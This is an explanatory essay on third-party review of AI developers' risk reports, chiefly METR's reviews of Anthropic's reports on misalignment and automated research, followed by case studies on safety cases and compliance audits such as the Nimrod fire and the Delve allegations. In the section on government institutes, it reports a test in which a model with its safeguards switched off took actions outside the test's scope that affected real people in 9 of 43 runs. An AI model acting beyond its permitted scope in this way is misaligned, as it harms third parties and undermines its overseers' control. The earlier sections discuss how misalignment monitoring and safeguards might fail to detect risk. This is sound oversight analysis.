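The January case occurred in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But Anthropic didn't find it for about seven months. In the 2025 review, METR had advised the company to put more effort into collecting incidents, so that a report of finding none would be more convincing. After the fourth case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

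### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered the danger that a model might automate research and development (R&D) and so speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe this way in any field. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

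METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) closely examines a survey whose most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest likelihood respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

That option covers everything from 0 to just under 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen it. Anthropic could then have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though its staff considered the outcome only slightly less likely than not. METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "less than 1 per cent" or letting people enter any percentage.

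Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Misunderstandings are plausible with such a complicated question, but Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk. It could therefore correct overestimates of the model's abilities, but would have missed an employee who misread the question and chose the lowest option. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

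One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its published summary, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Eleven of the 16 employees chose the lowest option at first, and 15 did after the follow-ups. The sixteenth gave no usable answer, which Anthropic counted as a no.

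METR also criticised the survey's wording. The title and opening line told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the framing and the small number of participants minor problems. It was more concerned about whether people can judge such things at all, because its own randomised trials on programmers' productivity had made it doubt employees' estimates of how AI affects their work.

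Anthropic's response led METR to publish two versions of the review. METR (2026) recommends the original, which lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version leaves out that issue and a minor one, because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report and make clear that one employee had never answered directly. The correction makes the description of the survey accurate but doesn't make the answers more informative.

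### A correct conclusion with inadequate support

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. But it marked itself "Uncertain" about whether the first claim was enough to establish that the risk was low.

METR found two gaps in that warrant. Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what would happen in other fields, such as biology, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. Anthropic also ruled out only full automation, but research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

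METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and after months of public use no one had credibly claimed that the model had automated any important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

The more likely it is that someone would have published a report if the model had the ability, the stronger the evidence that the lack of reports provides. The same reasoning applies to explanations missing from a system card. But this evidence accumulated after Anthropic released the model, so it could not have justified the release.

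### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, covered its models up to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its argument combined limits on what the models could secretly do, evidence that their aims were acceptable, and safeguards that would probably prevent harm if those aims were not acceptable.

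In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to the safeguards and the alignment training, which is meant to give a model acceptable aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

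Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough, has bad aims and gets past the safeguards. If each condition independently has a 10 per cent chance, the overall chance is 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who accepts the 10 per cent figure for capability but puts the other two at 50 per cent gets 1 in 40. Once models are certainly capable enough, the first estimate rises to 1 in 100 and the reviewer's to 1 in 4. These invented numbers illustrate why two people can agree that today's risk is fairly low but disagree sharply about next year's. METR's research, listed on its front page, indicates that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

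Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Because of those examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, METR found that publishing the redacted material would bring little benefit or do harm. Readers therefore can't assume that a redacted passage would leave their opinion unchanged, even when the developer had a good reason to remove it.

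### Greater access and heavier redaction

The October review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's systems. The level of access changed on 15 October, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with office space and company computers. It also gave up its veto over their risk analyses.

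METR published its first results under this arrangement in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that verdict. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could say that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table describing what it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider who saw it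 might reasonably reach a different conclusion.

The terms have varied between METR's projects. For example, when METR (2026) did a short evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit before including it in the model's system card.

| METR's work | Main material | Anthropic's rights over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Full report, internal documents, written answers, one checklist interview | Review before publication | No changes |
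| Automated research, May 2026 | Internal supplement and correspondence | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| Opus 5.5 evaluation, September 2026 | Included tests of the model over ten working days | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | No redactions, minor rewording by METR |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Internal report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

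A developer with a veto over publication could hide a bad verdict completely. In May, though, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it never appeared. Under the newer terms, the verdict is public, but readers have to rely much more on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

### Reviews of other developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over four weeks. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR could therefore show readers more of the basis for its conclusions than it could in November.

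The project assessed companies over a period of time, while most risk reports concern particular models around the time of release. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that repeated reviews of a whole company are much more promising for risks from misalignment. A model can do harm inside a company before its release, and an assessment made on release day comes too late to prevent that harm. METR also said that the broad analysis and deep access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

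Government institutes can produce their own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual security safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI reported the incident in August and published a further investigation in October, on the same day as Anthropic's assessment. Because AISI ran the tests itself, it didn't have to learn about the incident from Anthropic. But it was not reviewing the argument in a risk report, and its findings can't replace such a review.

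### How independent the reviewer is

METR has done most of these reviews, so its independence matters. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and not independent enough for the role. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees; Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a philanthropic organisation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

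Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges's essay objects that a bank can't send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. This objection holds even if METR's staff are honest, because a reviewer who expects to need access again next year has a reason to be lenient. Readers can't measure how much difference that makes.

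METR's reviews contain criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, including the miscounted answer and the October verdict on the company's case against misalignment. This suggests that METR doesn't simply approve whatever it receives. But in all five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. That agreement is what we would expect if the risk really was low, but also if the risk was higher and METR was lenient.

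If a strict reviewer endorses 95 per cent of true low-risk claims and 20 per cent of false ones, its endorsement is nearly five times as likely when the claim is true. For a lenient reviewer that endorses 95 per cent of true claims and 80 per cent of false ones, the ratio is only about 1.2. Readers can't tell from METR's record which reviewer it more closely resembles, because no one has independently established how large the risks were. A second organisation could help by reviewing the same unredacted files without seeing METR's verdict first.

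## Two cases in which the paperwork was complete and the support was missing

Readers can't yet compare METR's verdicts with the facts, but an accident or a leak occasionally allows that kind of comparison. In 2006 a British military aircraft exploded in flight, although it had a safety case and an independent adviser had signed off the work. An official inquiry established the facts. In 2026 anonymous former customers accused Delve, a company that sells compliance software, of supplying fabricated evidence for hundreds of security reports. Delve disputes the accusations, which remain unproven.

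### How the Nimrod caught fire

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that fuel could at any time touch pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage. The fire started there, in a compartment that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

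According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, three design changes created the danger. The manufacturer fitted the pipe, called the cross-feed duct, in about 1969. In about 1979 it added an extra air-conditioning unit, which drew hot air through the duct during flight. In about 1989 it installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. The inquiry concluded that the fuel most probably came from an overflow during refuelling. A valve released the surplus outside the aircraft, and the fuel ran back along the fuselage and got in through joints and seals. The next most likely source was a leak from a coupling between two fuel pipes.

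*MASSC Issue 3*, a Military Aviation Authority manual on safety cases for military aircraft, points out that if fuel did overflow, the valve and the duct would both have been working as designed on a correctly maintained aircraft. An inspection for broken parts would therefore have found nothing. To find the danger, someone had to think about how working parts could combine to start a fire, which is a large part of what a safety case is for.

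### What the safety case contained

In September 2002, new regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

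The safety case had an entry for the hazard that probably destroyed XV230. Hazard H73 was a fire caused by the cross-feed duct. BAE Systems left it "open", meaning that nobody had finished dealing with it, and "unclassified", meaning that nobody had graded it. People signed for the paperwork even though the company had left 40 per cent of all the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the misleading impression that the work was finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

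The project team didn't read BAE's reports carefully. It later graded H73 as "tolerable", when it plainly wasn't. Army Technology reported that the team's former leader told the inquest the team had considered an explosion in that compartment "improbable" and should have graded it higher. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the company's reports.

The safety case also contained statements that were simply false. The Military Aviation Authority goes through them one by one.

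| Statement in the safety case | What was true | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A detection and suppression system protected the area against fire | The area had neither | Anyone who looked inside |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight | Flight crews |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others | Maintenance engineers |
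| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 | Anyone with the maintenance records |

The error in the last row is very large. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, a rate of one leak per million hours would mean one leak in a century. Even if the rate applied to a single coupling and each aircraft had 100 of them, the fleet would have had one leak a year instead of 30.

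The authors could have found these errors by inspecting an aircraft, checking the maintenance records and talking to the people who flew and repaired it. But the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The full version was accessible from a single computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton.

### Thirty years of flying as evidence

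Haddon-Cave blamed the failure more on an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" than on dishonesty or indifference. The aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people involved thought they were documenting a fact that everybody already knew, and writing the safety case became "a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

The long flying record was evidence of safety, but weaker than it sounded. At the same assumed 10,000 hours a year, the fleet would have flown 300,000 hours in 30 years. Even if no aircraft had burned in that time, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of such fires would be about 1 in 100,000 hours, or one aircraft every ten years, which no air force would consider safe.

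Much of the record also predated the permanent refuelling equipment, which was fitted only from about 1989. By 2004 the fleet had flown with all three parts of the hazard for about 15 years. Counting only those years halves the hours and doubles the bound, to one aircraft every five years. The Nimrods had also aged, and the RAF was using them more heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

The safety record wasn't clean either. The fleet had already lost at least three aircraft, one of them after a fire that the crew couldn't put out. Engineers knew from experience that fuel could escape from the overflow valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call". A team that assumes the system is safe has little reason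 to search incident reports for signs that it isn't.

The project team was also under pressure because the Ministry of Defence was reorganising and cutting its support for aircraft in those years. *The Nimrod Review* records in its chapter on the cuts that the responsible part of the ministry aimed to reduce its costs by 20 per cent in five years. The team had a fairly junior person manage the safety case without proper supervision. Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety" and blamed structure, culture and procedure instead.

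The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its own failings and apologised unreservedly, in a statement kept by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### Twelve faults, and a better kind of safety case

Haddon-Cave went on to list twelve faults of military safety cases in general:

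- They are too long, sometimes because a thick report helps to justify the bill.
- Their language is hard to understand.
- They give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
- For old aircraft, the authors mostly dig up design papers from decades ago.
- Outside consultants write them, sometimes without ever having seen the aircraft.
- The people who operate and maintain the aircraft contribute little or nothing.
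- They cost too much for the risks they deal with.
- They treat an old aircraft as its designers drew it and ignore its age.
- Their authors write them only to comply with a rule, and tend to give the answer the customer wants.
- Auditors examine how the authors produced them, not whether the content is right.
- The authors argue that the aircraft is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe.
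- Once finished, they stay on the shelf.

Others had made many of these criticisms before. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes similar problems in nuclear safety cases, including a "good news culture" in which authors play down difficulties. It also notes that when authors rely on expert judgement, the experts usually support the claim.

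Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he recommended that the ministry keep them. He wanted the military to write its own, with a major role for crews and maintenance engineers, and to make them short, accessible and proportionate to the risk. He also proposed calling them "Risk Cases", to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.

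Giving crews and engineers a role is probably the most useful of these changes, because they could have corrected nearly everything in the table above. Doing the work in-house is less certain to help. The ministry's own project team carried out the third phase of the Nimrod's safety case and graded H73 as tolerable. Consultants also remained involved at first. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a second Nimrod safety case cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees.

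In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave counted 84 recommendations, almost all of which the government had accepted. One of the main results was the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. Its manual provides no template for a safety case because people could fill one in without much thought.

### The allegations against Delve

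Delve sells software that is supposed to automate much of the work of showing that a company protects its data. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, it had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, with backing from the start-up investor Y Combinator.

The accusations mainly concern SOC 2 reports. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls for protecting customers' data. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, if a company requires managers to check every month who can log in, a Type II auditor would ask for records of those checks. Unlike a crosswalk, a Type II report can therefore offer evidence that a company carries out its controls.

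In March 2026, a group of anonymous former customers calling itself DeepDelver published an analysis of a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of client reports. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the analysis found nearly identical standard language in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusions word for word, including a sentence with a missing word. The group also alleges that the conclusions were written before the observation periods had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence was missing, such as evidence of testing how staff would respond to an attack.

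DeepDelver's most serious allegation, in *Delve*, is that the company gave customers invented evidence of board meetings, tests and procedures that never took place. Customers could allegedly either adopt this evidence or do most of the work by hand. The group also alleges that Delve in effect wrote the auditors' findings, and that the supposedly American auditors were overseas firms working through US shell companies.

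Delve has publicly disputed the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several clients, including Wispr Flow and Lovable, have announced that they are moving to competitors. Delve has also left Y Combinator, according to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance company. These departures do not establish that the reports were false, since clients and investors may leave an accused company only to protect their own reputations. The accountant Blake Oliver takes the allegations seriously in his commentary *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* but states that he has not verified them.

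### Templates or fabrication

Delve's explanation could account for some of the evidence. Auditors who do their work properly also reuse standard wording, so their reports would share long passages. Even the missing word shows only that the reports came from a common text that nobody had corrected. That is a sign of carelessness, but an auditor who had tested every control could easily make the same mistake.

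The allegation about timing is harder to explain with templates. A Type II conclusion should depend on what happened during the whole period. If an auditor decides on it in March for a period that ends in June, the conclusion would be the same even if the company's security logs stopped working in April. But Captain Compliance describes the leaked reports as drafts. An auditor might fill in the expected results early and correct them later, which would be bad practice but not necessarily fraud. An investigator would need the final reports and the dated evidence behind each one to settle the question.

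An investigator could also check whether the reports list any exceptions, the term auditors use for lapses in a company's controls. Real companies have them, such as a forgotten monthly check or a former employee's account left open. If one honest Type II audit in ten finds at least one exception, the chance that 259 independent audits would find none is 0.9²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 700 billion. A complete lack of exceptions would therefore be much stronger evidence against the auditors than shared wording, which could come from honest auditors using the same template.

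A buyer who received only one of these reports couldn't have made these comparisons, and standard wording looks normal in a single report. The pattern became visible only when someone compared hundreds of reports.

### How the two cases differ

| | Nimrod | Delve |
|---|---|---|
| Standing of the account | Findings of an official inquiry | Allegations that the company disputes |
| Problem with the evidence | False statements and hazards that nobody had properly assessed | Invented records and conclusions written too early |
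| Who was supposed to check | The ministry's project team and QinetiQ | Outside auditors |
| Who depended on the result | The people who flew in the aircraft | Companies that gave their data to Delve's clients |
| How the problem came out | A fatal fire | A leaked spreadsheet |

Most of the false statements in the Nimrod safety case referred to something real, such as a duct or a layer of insulation, but described it wrongly. A reader who checked the document against the aircraft could have found several errors in an afternoon. If the allegations against Delve are true, some of its clients' records described things that never happened, such as board meetings. A reader couldn't inspect such a meeting but could still ask the directors whether they remembered it.

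The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case mostly believed their conclusion, so a rule against lying would not have saved the aircraft. A fabricator knows which records are false and can make them look tidier than real ones. A check for honest mistakes, such as a search for missing documents, may therefore score a fabricated file higher than a truthful one.

### Why checkbox compliance persists

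Checkbox compliance means producing the documents a rule requires without achieving the rule's purpose. Two scholars explain why it can persist even when few of the people involved are dishonest.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described audits as "rituals of verification" in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the late twentieth century, auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other fields. Auditors can't directly examine everything a hospital does, so they examine its system for controlling its own work. The hospital learns to produce records that auditors can check, and these records reassure outsiders whether or not they show much about how well it treats patients. Power argued that audits had spread because people wanted this reassurance, despite little evidence that audits achieved their aims.

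*Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman, describes how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination but left unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers introduced written policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures, some of which worked, while others were largely symbolic. Over time, the employers' own idea of compliance became part of the law, as judges came to accept the existence of such policies as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, often without asking whether they had any effect.

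Power's account fits the Nimrod well. The safety case reassured the people who signed it, and the auditors of military safety cases looked at process. Edelman's account is closer to the market for SOC 2 reports. Few buyers could define "good security" precisely, so they ask for a report, and the report gradually becomes what they mean by it. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how buyers relax and move on once a vendor hands over a report.

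The person who pays for an assessment is usually not the person who depends on it. A company that needs a SOC 2 report chooses the auditor and pays the fee. It wants a clean report soon, so an auditor who finds problems may lose the client to someone less thorough. The company's customers bear the risk if the report is wrong, but they don't choose the auditor. Many of them never read past the first page, because their own procedures require only that a report be on file. The ministry likewise paid for a safety case that most of the aircrew at risk had never heard of.

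Checking form also takes much less time than checking substance. Suppose an auditor has 100 controls to examine. Confirming that a control has a signed policy might take five minutes, or a little over eight hours for all 100. Finding out whether the control works might take half a day, or 50 working days for all 100. If both audits produce similar-looking reports, few clients will pay for the longer one.

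### What checklists are good for

However, the Nimrod case also provides some of the best evidence for using checklists. One line on a checklist, "Has somebody classified and closed every hazard?", would have exposed the state of the safety case at handover. A clerk who knew nothing about aircraft could have answered it. A list of required steps would also have revealed that the project team had not followed its own safety plan or properly appointed an independent safety adviser. The problem was that people acted as if the checks were complete when many were not.

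Signed documents also let investigators hold people responsible. Haddon-Cave could identify who had left H73 open, who had graded it as tolerable and who had signed without reading, because the paperwork recorded these decisions. He criticised particular managers at BAE Systems, in the project team and at QinetiQ. If the ministry had relied on conversations among experienced engineers, the aircraft might have been no safer, and the inquiry would have had much less evidence.

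Some simple checks of form also provide evidence about substance, because an auditor who invents results will often fail them. A buyer can compare the date of a conclusion with the date of the last piece of evidence, and a regulator can compare an auditor's reports with one another. These checks are most useful when a failure leads to a closer look and the inquiry continues even after a pass. For example, a buyer might pick three controls from a clean report and ask to see the original records.

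### How failure happens, and how often

The *Nimrod Review* is good evidence of how a safety case can fail. It traces one hazard from the aircraft's design, through an open entry in a log and a wrong grade, to a fire, and names the people who could have stopped it at each step. Engineers in other industries can look for the same sequence in their own work.

Neither case shows how common such failures are. Haddon-Cave examined the Nimrod's safety case because the aircraft had exploded, and people studied Delve's reports because someone had leaked them. An air force with two worthless safety cases out of 200 could have an accident that led to an inquiry like Haddon-Cave's, and so could an air force with 100 out of 200. The figure of 493 reports out of 494 can't be applied to SOC 2 reports in general, because all of those reports came from one company's clients.

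Haddon-Cave did find his twelve faults in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, but that phrase does not give a count. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* makes a related objection, that the engineer Nancy Leveson's critique of safety cases gives this one accident too much space. Public inquiries also concentrate on disasters by design. If a safety case leads engineers to reroute a hot pipe and the aircraft then flies without incident for twenty years, no inquiry examines why.

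## Surveys and studies of whether safety cases work

Researchers have rarely compared systems that have safety cases with similar systems that don't, which they would have to do to find out how many accidents safety cases prevent. Most of the evidence consists of opinions, literature reviews and studies of the safety case documents.

### Leveson's objections and Wilkinson's reply

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, advised the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Many people were then suggesting that the United States require safety cases for offshore drilling, as Britain does. Leveson studied the subject and argued against the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She later summarised her arguments in a mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014).

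Leveson's main argument concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they find reasons to believe it is. Leveson believes that reviewers have the same bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the Nimrod inquiry raised much the same problems.

Leveson also doubts that regulators can judge every kind of argument a company might make. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted the companies' probability calculations. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer.

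Even competent regulators need enough staff. According to Leveson, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She expected American safety cases to get hardly any scrutiny.

Finally, she argues that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. Civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies mainly on detailed rules.

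Wilkinson, who had helped to develop Britain's offshore regime and was advising the US Chemical Safety Board on Deepwater Horizon, wrote a reply in December 2011 and revised it in 2014. He objected most strongly to Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". She gave no source for it, and he said the published North Sea data didn't support it. He accepted that confirmation bias was a danger, but thought the remedy was a regulator who challenges the document. He also agreed that there had been few rigorous studies.

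Wilkinson was right to ask for a source. But the North Sea figures he cited began in the late 1990s, and the safety case rules took effect in 1993, so the figures can't show whether accidents became rarer when the rules were introduced.

Leveson's comparison with aviation has a different weakness, which is that governments often introduced safety cases after disasters in dangerous industries. Those industries could have worse records than aviation even if safety cases had saved many lives, just as people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't. Leveson warned in the same thread against attributing a country's accident rate to how it regulates.

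Neither of them measured whether confirmation bias is worse with safety cases than with detailed rules. An inspector with a checklist may also expect to find everything in order. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin wrote in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) that a special link between the bias and safety cases would be important and worrying if it were real.

When another researcher stressed that strong review was needed, Leveson replied that review can't solve the problem if engineers lack adequate methods of analysis. Wilkinson's remedy depends on such methods. If no test can reveal whether a system has a dangerous fault, a tough regulator can reject the argument but can't find the fault.

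### What happened in the North Sea

The offshore rules followed the explosion of the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, which killed 167 people. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, studied the rules' early effects in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). The evaluation combined surveys by researchers at Aberdeen University with the regulator's own records.

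Managers at 21 companies generally supported the rules. Nine said the rules had directly influenced how their companies managed safety. Ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, which had recommended safety cases. The researchers therefore couldn't cleanly separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the disaster. They estimated that complying with the rules had cost about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

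Of the 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 per cent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks, and eight people said it made them less confident. Almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from the regulator to the company. The people who signed the Nimrod's safety case were also confident before one of the aircraft crashed, so the workers' answers are evidence about morale rather than about whether safety cases reduce risk.

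The regulator also examined thirteen safety cases that estimated risk before and after planned improvements. The estimates implied four deaths a year across the thirteen installations before the improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. The other ten installations together accounted for the rest, about half a death a year.

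These figures came from calculations in the safety cases themselves, so an overoptimistic company would have reported a large improvement whether or not its workers became safer. The regulator also warned that other laws, business decisions and the companies' response to Piper Alpha had probably contributed to any improvement.

The records of the regulator's reviews are better evidence. By March 1995, its assessors had raised 13 problems that companies had to solve before the regulator would accept a safety case, and 575 that might have prevented acceptance. Companies responded with changes such as new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes. Anyone can inspect a fire barrier that a company installed because an assessor questioned its safety case. But the records don't show whether an inspector with a list of detailed rules would have demanded the same barrier.

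*Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) makes the much bolder claim that the North Sea's recurring major accidents have stopped since the rules came in. If disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha happened once in 15 years on average and the rules changed nothing, the chance of 28 years without one would still be about 15 per cent. Technology and working practices also changed over those years, and Zotov does not compare the North Sea platforms with similar ones that had no safety cases.

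### Reviews that looked for evidence

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. In early 2011, specialists wrote a quick review of each industry. Two other experts checked each review, and the findings were discussed at a workshop. This method was less thorough than a systematic review and could have missed some studies.

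The reviewers concluded that industries had adopted safety cases because it seemed plausible that spelling out the reasoning would help, not because anyone had shown that it did. Apart from case studies and anecdotes, they found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases was more effective than regulation without them. This conclusion is more credible because some of the reviewers had spent years developing methods for safety cases and had little reason to play down favourable results.

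The industry records were hard to interpret. A review of the rules for British sites that handle dangerous chemicals found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. The railways introduced safety cases when they were privatised in the 1990s, and serious train accidents continued to become rarer. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped to maintain that trend through a disruptive period. They may be right, but the trend could also have continued if neither privatisation nor safety cases had affected safety.

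Five years later, the evidence had hardly improved. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) call it "weak" and warn that the field risks a crisis of legitimacy. The main earlier study they found, a NASA report from 2017, relied on existing literature and on interviews in which people assessed their own work. Other publications described large projects that had used safety cases and succeeded, but those projects might have succeeded without them.

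Habli and colleagues point out that few safety practices of any kind have passed a rigorous test. They also think a safety case is very unlikely to have no effect, because it takes time and money away from other work, often other safety work. The useful comparison is therefore between a safety case and the best alternative use of the same effort. Suppose the triage vendor's engineers spend six months on a safety case and find two dangerous faults. If they would have found five by spending that time testing the assistant, the safety case has made patients less safe.

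### Fallacies in three real safety cases

A document study can show whether the reasoning in safety cases is sound, though it can't measure accidents. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two were preliminary cases concerning European air traffic control, and the third concerned a proposed store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay. Two reviewers read each case separately, marked reasoning they considered faulty, and then agreed on which comments identified real fallacies.

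| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Distinct fallacies | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste store | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Managing the whole of European airspace | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

(Reviewer A's count for the waste store leaves out one comment that both later agreed was mistaken.)

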